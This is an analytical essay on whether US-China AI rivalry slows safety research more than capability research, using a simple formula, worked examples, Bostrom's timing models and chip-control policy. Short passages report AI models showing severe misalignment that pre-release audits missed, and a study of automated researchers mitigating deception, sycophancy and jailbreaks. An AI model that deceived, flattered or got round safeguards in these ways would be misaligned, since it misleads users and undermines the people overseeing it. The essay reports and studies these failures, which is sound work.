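# Does international rivalry slow AI safety progress more than it slows AI capability progress?

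## The question and how to compare the two slowdowns

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. Other people, often at the same companies, work to make those systems more capable. Both kinds of work now take place amid competition between the United States and China, and between the firms that build AI in each country.

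International rivalry affects the pace of both safety and capability work. When Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, Chinese developers have less computing power for training, and some dangerous capabilities may arrive later. This delay gives safety researchers more time, but the same rivalry can also slow their work by cutting researchers off from one another, keeping useful findings secret and drawing people and money towards winning. If safety work slows more than capability work, the world will be less prepared for dangerous systems even though they arrive later. Rivalry can also make these capabilities arrive sooner, because governments and firms that fear losing tend to invest more and refuse to pause. Whether rivalry leaves more or less safety work done by the time dangerous capabilities arrive therefore depends on how it changes both rates of progress.

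### Terms

*Capability progress* is growth in what AI systems can do, whether or not they are safe. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, says that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The *frontier* consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not, so a company that tests a finished model for six months before selling it has not slowed the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also distinguishes holding back a release from *pacing*, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than one could.

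*Safety progress* is growth in the knowledge, tools and institutions that keep AI systems of a given capability from causing serious harm. It includes methods for shaping what an AI system tries to do, limits on what it can access, tests for dangerous abilities, and bodies that can inspect and enforce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the phrase more narrowly in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, treating the abilities to measure risk and to restrain development as two separate factors. Here, tests and enforcement bodies count as safety progress, while a decision to slow down counts as slower capability progress.

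A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which inadequate safety could bring disaster. In Carlsmith's simple model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it can build or deploy safely. Problems begin when the frontier moves outside the safety range. Some developers may already have come near such a point in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

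*Rivalry* is competition in which states, or firms with state backing, treat another's gain in AI as their own loss. Its most intense form is a race. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an actor races if its main aim in AI development is to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Such an actor avoids rules or promises that would slow its own work, and it tries to slow its competitors. These behaviors have opposite effects on the pace of AI, so knowing that rivalry exists isn't enough to tell whether dangerous capabilities will arrive earlier or later.

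### Who competes with whom in late 2026

American companies lead in AI capability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports standings from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between them. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, so part of the gap may come from the scoring.

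Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Some of the Chinese developers belong to conglomerates with other income, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, while others, such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, depend on their models. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

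The American and Chinese governments both have policies that reduce the computing power available in China, at least for a time. The United States uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to a rival, although it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. In the autumn of 2026 it also tightened the rules under which data centres elsewhere in Asia rent out computing power to Chinese companies. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, Tencent's president then told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow. Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

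The same governments talk to each other about AI risk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and to open a direct channel for serious incidents, while still competing for supremacy (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation",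 whereas Xi had argued in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

Chip controls are enough to establish rivalry as defined above, which does not require a race. Some scholars doubt that the two countries are in one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as evidence that it has no consistent racing policy, though the newer restrictions weaken that point.

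### Three baselines

Saying that rivalry delays AI means that AI arrives later than it would in a world without rivalry. Such a world could take several forms, and the answer depends on which one we use for comparison.

In one of them, the leading states cooperate: they share safety findings and can agree to restrain frontier development. Rendall and colleagues review proposals for this, ranging from a worldwide moratorium on frontier development to an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the 1946 plans for controlling atomic energy. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, expects that a world with ideal coordination would restrain the development of superintelligence for several years while learning how to make it safe. Rivalry very probably speeds up capability and slows safety compared with such a world. But Carlsmith also regards serious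 international restraint as hard to achieve, and a baseline that nobody can reach is of limited use in judging a policy.

Another baseline is a single project so far ahead that no competitor's progress forces it to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for an American lead partly because the leader could "cash in" some of its advantage to do extra safety work. It is unclear whether rivalry speeds up or slows down capability progress compared with this baseline. A lone project could go slowly because it has no one to race, but it might also go faster by gathering chips and staff that competitors would otherwise divide. The effect on safety progress is also unclear, because it depends on how much the one project cares about safety and how many outsiders can check its work. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat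 a safety regime as an important goal.

The remaining baseline keeps competing firms but removes the hostility between their states. Firms would still face much of the pressure to hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which all companies invest less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay much the same. But there would be no chip controls, barriers between researchers, public money for winning, or argument that regulation at home would hand victory to a foreign rival. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that domestic regulation could restrain firms within one country, but says foreign competition complicates the case for it. Compared with this baseline, rivalry could well slow capability, since export controls directly affect Chinese developers and the commercial race would have gone on anyway. This baseline is therefore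 the most favourable to the argument that rivalry buys time, and it best isolates the effect of international hostility.

### The formula

Let capability advance at a rate *c* per year, and let the threshold lie *K* units above the present frontier. The threshold is then *K*/*c* years away. If safety work advances at a rate *s* per year, the amount done on arrival is:

*sK*/*c*

Now suppose that rivalry cuts the rate of capability progress by a fraction *a* and the rate of safety progress by a fraction *b*. The new rates are *c*(1 − *a*) and *s*(1 − *b*), and the amount of safety work done on arrival becomes:

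(*sK*/*c*) × (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)

Rivalry multiplies the baseline amount by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*). This factor is greater than one only if *a* is greater than *b*, so a delay helps only when capability slows by a larger fraction than safety does. The factor does not depend on the distance to the threshold or the present speed of either field, so people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on the test. A speed-up counts as a negative value of *a* or *b*.

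If a capability threshold is four years away without rivalry, four years' worth of safety work, measured at its baseline pace, will be done by the time it is reached. If rivalry slows capability progress by 20 per cent (*a* = 0.2), the threshold is five years away instead, because four divided by 0.8 is five. If rivalry also slows safety work by 30 per cent (*b* = 0.3), only 3.5 years' worth gets done in those five years, so the world is less prepared despite the extra year. If it slows safety work by only 10 per cent (*b* = 0.1), 4.5 years' worth gets done, and the world is better prepared than it would have been without rivalry.

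If rivalry instead speeds up capability progress by 25 per cent and doesn't change the pace of safety work, the threshold arrives after 3.2 years, with 3.2 years' worth of safety work done. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a more extreme case, in which racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to learn from systems at each level of capability before the next level replaces them. In the example above, they would have done two years' worth of safety work when the threshold arrives.

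The same arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. The table uses invented figures to compare the same rivalrous world, where a threshold is four years away and safety work advances by one unit a year, with each of the three alternatives.

| Baseline | Years to the threshold | Safety units per year | Safety work on arrival | Rivalrous world by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
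| Cooperating states | 6 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 4.0, much worse |
| Single leading project | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.0, no difference |
| Competing firms, no hostility between states | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.85 | 4.0, slightly better |

Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree on whether rivalry helps safety if one compares rivalry with cooperation between states and the other compares it with competition between firms.

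### What the formula assumes

The formula treats both rates as constant. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems start speeding up AI research. Acceleration can make a delay much shorter than the formula implies. Suppose that capability advances by one unit in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, so that it reaches a threshold of 15 units at the end of the fourth year. If rivalry cuts each year's advance by 20 per cent, capability is at 12 units by then, and developers gain the missing three in less than three months of the fifth year. If rivalry also slows safety work by 10 per cent, only 3.8 years' worth is done when capability reaches the threshold, compared with four years' worth without rivalry, even though *a* is greater than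 *b*.

This result holds if the acceleration depends on the date, for example because investors put in more money every year. If progress accelerates because AI systems contribute to their own development, its pace depends on the level already reached. A 20 per cent cut in pace at every level then stretches four years to five, as before.

Another assumption is that safety requires a fixed amount of work, though nobody knows how much. Carlsmith treats the problem's technical difficulty as set by nature, so people can discover it but not change it. In the worked example, every case ends safely if two years' worth of work is enough, and none does if ten years' worth is necessary. Gaining half a year's worth of work changes the outcome only if the required amount falls between the totals with and without that gain, so the gain is best understood as a change in the odds of a safe outcome.

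Rivalry may also increase what is needed for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that technical control over AI would not stop a state that is losing the race from starting a preventive war, and that preventing one would require some political agreement. Friendly states would have less need of such an agreement. They also note that most current methods for making AI systems behave as intended probably work only within a limited range of capability. Some safety work may therefore lose value as AI advances, so the timing of a delay matters as well as its length.

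The formula also treats safety progress as independent of capability, which is perhaps its weakest assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and then criticise, the opposing view that safety progress depends on capability. On this view, safety researchers learn from studying powerful systems, since results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful systems can themselves do safety research. Delaying frontier systems would then also delay safety work.

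Suppose that half of safety progress advances at the same rate as capability, the other half advances at a constant rate per year, and rivalry does not directly harm either half. If four years of capability progress takes five years instead, the first half still yields two years' worth of safety work and the second yields 2.5. The total is 4.5, compared with five if all safety progress were independent of capability. So *b* is effectively 0.1 even though rivalry has not directly obstructed any safety work. If all safety progress advanced at the same rate as capability, *b* would always equal *a*, and neither a delay nor a speed-up would make any difference.

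There are two reasons to doubt this extreme version. First, researchers need time to study a powerful system as well as access to it, and slower development gives them longer with each generation of models. Second, much of what safety requires is social, and legislatures deliberate at their own speed while institutions need years to adjust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI can help somewhat here, for example by improving political deliberation, but they find it implausible that progress in machine learning would be enough to keep AGI out of the hands of malicious actors or to settle relations between Washington and Beijing. It seems reasonable to expect a partial dependence, which shrinks the benefit of any delay without removing it.

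A delay may not be worthwhile even if it allows more safety work, because people may die while waiting for the benefits of AI. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, so each year without it means deaths it might have prevented. On this view, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls during it. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year for civilisation. A delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. That estimate is for a deliberate pause under ideal conditions, in which people use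 the time for safety. They may not do so if the delay comes from hostility.

### The premises of the argument that rivalry buys time

The argument needs three things to be true at once:

1. Rivalry delays the frontier.
2. Safety work slows by a smaller fraction than capability work.
3. Developers and governments use the time gained to make AI safer.

Delaying the frontier is harder than delaying a follower. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. Measures that stop them from following it would therefore widen the gap without slowing the frontier. If an American company is the first to cross the threshold, these measures would not change when that happens.

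Slowing the follower can still matter for safety. Carlsmith notes that developers differ in how powerful a system they can handle safely, and the one behind may be less careful. In that case, the formula has to use the follower's own rate of progress and distance from the threshold. It then gives the delay in the danger from the follower, while the danger from the leader still arrives on its original date.

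Scholars have reasoned about the relative slowing of safety work more than they have measured it. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and resources from safety research and to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competitors would put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities and into fending off adversaries. These arguments make it likely that *b* is positive in a race, but they do not show how large it is relative to *a*, which the formula depends on.

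The time gained must also go to safety. Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead" when a developer is far enough ahead to slow down and spend more time on safety without falling behind. The developer has only as much time as its lead provides, and it must want to spend that time on safety. Research results alone are not enough. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a test that reveals a danger has little value if no one can stop the system's development or release.

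Developers slowed by a rival's actions may have even less reason to use the delay for safety research. The smaller Chinese companies are unprofitable and, as Hindustan Times reports, must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to operate. When such a company loses part of its computing power, its progress slows. It also has a strong incentive to put its remaining computing power into the next model, and safety research is one of the easier things to cut.

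## Which delays help safety research

The basic formula gives every year of delay the same value, but a year can help safety research a lot or very little. Extra time helps more than extra people when the research consists of steps that must be done in order. But if the research requires studying models that don't exist yet, extra time may help little until someone builds them.

### The argument from serial work

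One argument that a slower world favours safety began as a question about economic growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, asked whether slow growth would improve the odds of "Friendly AI" (FAI), meaning advanced AI that has good goals and keeps them as it improves itself. His argument has five premises:

1. The future depends mainly on whether researchers learn to build friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one.
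2. Safety research is mostly serial work, because each insight builds on earlier ones.
3. Capability research is easier to split among many people, who can each contribute a piece.
4. Capability research also gains more from raw computing power.
5. Economic growth brings more people and money into both fields.

If these premises hold, growth speeds up capability research more than safety research. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035. He thought deliberately slowing the economy would be risky and ineffectual, and he did not propose it.

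Suppose safety requires eight successive steps of a year each, and dangerous AI requires 80 person-years of work that any number of people can share. Ten capability researchers then need eight years, and the safety researchers finish just in time. If growth doubles both workforces, the capability researchers need only four years. The safety researchers still need a year for each step, so they have finished only four steps when dangerous AI arrives. If a slump halves both workforces, capability takes 16 years and safety still takes eight.

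The premise about computing power is the most relevant to rivalry, because chip controls restrict computing power. A commenter asked Yudkowsky about a world in which chips improved by only 4 or 5 per cent a year. He guessed that this world would be much more likely to survive, because its developers would start with much weaker hardware and use much better algorithms.

### Replies to the argument

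The researcher Katja Grace accepted the other premises but argued that economic growth favours serial work. When an economy grows without adding many people, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel. Her argument applies less well to an AI race, because a race also draws in new people, who mostly add parallel work.

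In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai reached the same conclusion without relying on serial work. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI 2,000, and that people put ten units a year into unfriendly AI and one into friendly AI. In a stagnant economy, unfriendly AI is 100 years away. If both efforts grow by 5 per cent a year, it is about 35 years away. Researchers complete the same 100 units of safety work in either case, but with growth there are about 65 fewer years in which something could change the balance. Yudkowsky's example of such a change was that the movement of people who worried about the problem was growing faster than the economy, and new laws and treaties would be another.

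Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument needs too many things to be true at once. He counted five: the type of AI that people build must matter more than anything else for the future; it must come soon, with relevant work already under way; success must depend on a theory of how AI keeps its goals stable; that theory must be hard mainly because its steps have to be done one after another; and a 1 per cent boost to the economy must noticeably change how much AI research is done in parallel. Christiano didn't think he could defend giving any of these more than an even chance, and he gave all five together less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that people can make almost any event look improbable if they split one route to it into many steps and ignore the other routes.

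Two of Christiano's doubts apply less to rivalry in 2026, because developers are already working on the relevant systems and chip controls affect AI directly rather than by slowing the whole economy. His doubts about goal stability and serial depth remain, the latter because much current safety research consists of training and testing models, which many teams can do at once.

Other commenters on Yudkowsky's post doubted that safety work is so serial. owencb pointed out that institutions such as peer review already make serial work more parallel, and that this has helped mathematicians explore new areas quickly. Vaniver suspected that people often think their own work is more serial than it is. If owencb is right, rivalry could make safety research more serial by keeping researchers from checking and using each other's results.

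The commenter Kawoomba questioned whether slow growth means slow AI. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow economic growth but strongly speed up research on advanced technologies with both civilian and military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the world economy that other influences can easily outweigh the effect of growth. Christiano added that people trying to win a war would be more likely to run a less safe AI. A slowdown caused by hostility therefore lacks much of what made slow growth attractive to Yudkowsky, who hoped for research at a less frenzied pace.

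### Slowing some technologies more than others

A more selective policy would slow dangerous technologies and leave the rest of the economy alone. *Differential technological development* is the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. In the basic formula, the goal is to slow capability by a larger fraction than safety, and preferably to speed safety up.

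Bostrom applied the idea to computer hardware in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of that chapter, he considers faster hardware progress bad on balance for humanity's long-term future. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. It also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building, and it gives a better chance to small projects, which may be less careful about safety.

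Chip controls fit this reasoning fairly well, even though governments may have other motives for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists chip export restrictions among the policies that would probably slow AI somewhat, though people may support or oppose them mainly for reasons unrelated to when AGI arrives. But a government that wants an advantage over its rival has no particular reason to spare safety research.

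### Early and late delays

The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. Bostrom separates the period before AGI is technically ready from any pause between that point and its wide deployment. Because researchers can learn more from AGI itself than from its weaker predecessors, he expects a "safety windfall" once it is ready. He divides the whole period into stages:

| Stage | Possible length | Pace of safety progress |
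|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready | Unknown | Moderate |
| Just after it is ready | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Later | Several years | Moderate again, as the easier problems run out |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow |

The lengths and speeds are assumptions, but recent experience supports the idea that researchers learn what to look for by studying real systems. Anthropic admitted in a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had not warned of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The case is also a reason for caution about the windfall, because Anthropic's auditors had the actual models to study before release and still missed the problem.

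A small example shows how much the timing of a delay can matter. Suppose that a capability threshold is four years away, and that safety researchers complete one unit of work in each of the first three years and three units in the last year, when they can study models close to the threshold, for a total of six. An extra year at the start raises the total to seven, while an extra year at the end raises it to nine.

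If rivalry causes the delay, it may also slow safety research throughout the period. The table shows how much safety research would have to slow to cancel the benefit of the extra year.

| Delay | Years to the threshold | Safety work on arrival | Cut that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 units | – |
| One extra early year | 5 | 7 units | 14 per cent |
| One extra late year | 5 | 9 units | 33 per cent |

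The basic formula would put the limit at 20 per cent for both delays, because it treats all years alike. If rivalry slows safety work by 20 per cent, researchers complete 5.6 units with the early delay, fewer than they would have without it, and 7.2 units with the late delay. Further late years would probably add less, since Bostrom expects the fast progress to end.

Bostrom also calculates how long people should wait before launching AGI. In his simplest model, AGI is already available, and safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant fraction each year. People keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best waiting time is:

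*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

Here *p* is the initial risk that a launch kills everyone, and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers it. He sets the present annual death rate, *m*, at 1/40 and the rate after a successful launch, *n*, at 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is one or less, then under the model it is best to launch at once.

In this model, a long delay makes sense only if researchers use it to make steady progress on safety. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. The best wait falls to 3.9 years if the annual cut is 50 per cent, and to 1.7 years if it is 90 per cent, because the work is soon done. But if safety work cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is zero.

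These waiting times depend on an ethical choice to count only the interests of people alive today. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that this is the correct stance. He notes in the paper that his earlier work showed very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. People who reject the ethical stance can still accept that safety research may go fastest near the end of AI development.

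A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* makes a similar point without assuming a pause. The commenter cares most about the time between a basic understanding of how to build AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guesses that each doubling of that time could be worth about 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the future.

Rivalry is more likely to produce early delays than late ones. Chip controls slow a rival's developers as soon as they take effect, whether or not safety researchers have useful models to study. A late pause requires someone to stop just as the most powerful systems come within reach. Bostrom thinks a leader could use its lead to pause at that point, but that strong competition leaves less room to do so. When he wrote, he judged any lead to be a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries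 could suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest AI centres were idle. A joint pause would require more trust than the present rivalry allows.

An early pause can also make a later one harder to arrange. Bostrom warns that people may decide the early pause was pointless and refuse another when one would do more good.

### When AI systems do the safety research

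AI systems that can do safety research would make the final period before the threshold even more valuable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well automated researchers built from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could mitigate ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

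For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one safety test for each failure from the agents, to check that the improvement was real.

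The leading method improved on the untrained model in the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The human ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea for each of the seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

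The comparison is biased in the agents' favor because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which may have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat it as a direct contest. They also chose problems for which good tests already exist. An agent can improve quickly when a program scores each attempt, but many harder problems have no such test, such as detecting information that a model has learned but does not include in its answers.

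Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers had agents work on the harder problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers there too, according to the company's *Alignment Science Blog*. Another study on the blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Adding agents may therefore speed up safety research but make its results less trustworthy. All this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

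These results weaken the serial-work argument where problems have clear tests. Each step must still follow the one before it, but an agent can complete a step in hours. This resembles Grace's case, in which each researcher gets more sequential work done. The argument remains stronger for the theoretical insights Yudkowsky had in mind, because no program can score them.

Automation also makes early delays less valuable relative to late ones. If AI agents raise the last year's output in the earlier example from three units to ten, the total without a delay is 13 units. An extra early year brings it to 14, and an extra late year brings it to 23. An early delay adds little because it also postpones the arrival of the agents.

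But the same agents can speed up capability research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. If AI agents shorten the last stage from a year to three months, safety researchers complete only 2.5 units in it. With the three units from the earlier years, the total is 5.5, less than the six they would have completed without AI help. Faster safety research helps only if capability research does not speed up even more, or if developers slow down long enough to use it.

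### Catching up after a delay

A delay can also make progress faster once it ends. If governments stop developers from training new frontier models while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers will have much better resources when they resume. AI researchers call these unused resources an *overhang*. Bostrom warns that an overhang could cause explosive advances that are more dangerous than steady progress. People would also have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems that steady progress would have produced first. In an extreme case, a pause could last until consumer hardware can run dangerous models, which no government could then control.

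Even a modest jump can cancel the benefit of an early delay. In the original example, an extra early year adds one unit of safety work, while researchers complete three units a year in the last stage. If developers catch up by shortening the last stage by four months, researchers lose the one unit they gained. A larger jump leaves the world less prepared than no delay would have.

Hardware and ideas can accumulate during a delay, and how much depends on the kind of delay. A ban on large training runs leaves existing chips available for later use, and factories can keep making more. Chip controls reduce the number of chips in the rival country, so hardware doesn't accumulate there in the same way, though ideas still can. If Chinese developers respond to a shortage by finding methods that need less computing power, they could advance quickly once they obtain more chips, either from domestic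 factories or because the US relaxes its controls.

A short pause close to AGI leaves less time for an overhang to build up, and it comes when researchers have the most useful systems to study. In Bostrom's models, the best choice is often a pause of this kind, lasting months or a few years once AGI is ready. A longer pause carries more risk of a jump in capabilities, unless governments also limit the growth of computing power and algorithm research.

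## Whether rivalry slows or speeds the leading developers

Chip controls mainly slow Chinese developers, which trail the leading American companies. Rivalry can therefore delay the frontier only if it slows those American companies in some other way, and by more than it speeds them up.

### What could slow the leaders

When developers hide their results from one another, they repeat each other's experiments. Suppose American and Chinese researchers each do 100 units of work, and 30 units on each side go to the same questions. Together they answer 170 units' worth of questions instead of the 200 they could have answered by sharing, a loss of 15 per cent. Most of the loss falls on the follower, though, because the follower usually repeats what the leader has already done.

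Publishing less slows the field in a similar way. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed much less about o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI had commercial competitors at home, so it would probably have kept its methods secret even if the United States and China had been on friendly terms. Rivalry between states therefore explains only part of the secrecy.

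Limits on hiring could slow the leading developers, because American laboratories recruit worldwide and researchers bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Trade barriers probably slow them less. American chipmakers lose Chinese customers, but while chips are scarce, developers elsewhere can buy the chips that cannot go to China.

Fear of theft may be the most direct way rivalry slows the leading developers. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the model's parameters. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company has also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Others besides foreign spies might steal a model, and Anthropic also wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its makers' intentions). Still,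 a company with no hostile state to fear could probably spend less time on security.

### Public money and private research

The US government treats AI as a contest with China. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump rescinded an order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. His AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", then called for removing barriers to AI development. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that such a programme could start the race that the commission claimed to be responding to. Arbel and Tokson argue that investment in general has the same effect, because each country sees the other's spending as a threat and responds by spending more.

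In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied how far military research spending draws in private money. They compared public and private research spending across industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and across French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or try to rescue ones in decline. They therefore looked at defence research, which governments expand or cut largely for military and political reasons. They predicted each industry's defence funding from the country's total defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it, and used these predictions to isolate changes in public funding that had little to do with the industry's own prospects.

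A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by 5 to 6 per cent. Companies employed more researchers, so the extra money did not just raise wages. Private research also grew in the same industry in other countries, which suggests that one country's defence spending can speed up work abroad.

These results make it plausible that a military contest speeds up a technology, but the estimate does not apply directly to AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at roughly $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. If the estimate held, an extra $180 million from the Pentagon would lead a company that spends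 $20 billion to spend another $1 billion, which is unlikely. Investors fund AI mainly because they expect it to sell, and defence research probably adds little to spending on that scale.

Rivalry may matter more through its effect on regulation. Transformer traces the argument that regulation would help China to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told US senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the Senate a similar warning in 2023, and supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws later used the argument in advertisements. Some of the people who make this argument surely believe it. But companies usually have other reasons to oppose regulation, and without China they would have warned about lost jobs or lost innovation instead. Rivalry gives them a stronger argument in Washington.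 The policy analyst Samm Sacks told Transformer that people there can get almost anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

### Faster releases and leaking ideas

Competition may also shorten the gaps between releases. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026. By NDTV's own count, the big American developers released at least ten to 12 that month, including variants and updates. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pace is clearly fast, but these counts don't show that international rivalry is the cause, because American companies also release models to win customers from each other. The counts also give a minor variant the same weight as a new frontier model.

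Arbel and Tokson argue that a country that races ahead also speeds up its competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks. Companies publish papers and release open-weight models. Rivals hire away researchers, and spies may steal unpublished work. Some developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

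A successful release shows competitors what is possible, even if the developer keeps its methods secret. OpenAI did not disclose the methods behind o1, but the release in September 2024 proved that a model could do much better by using more computation on each answer. Competitors then knew where to direct their efforts, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the timing alone does not prove that o1 led to R1.

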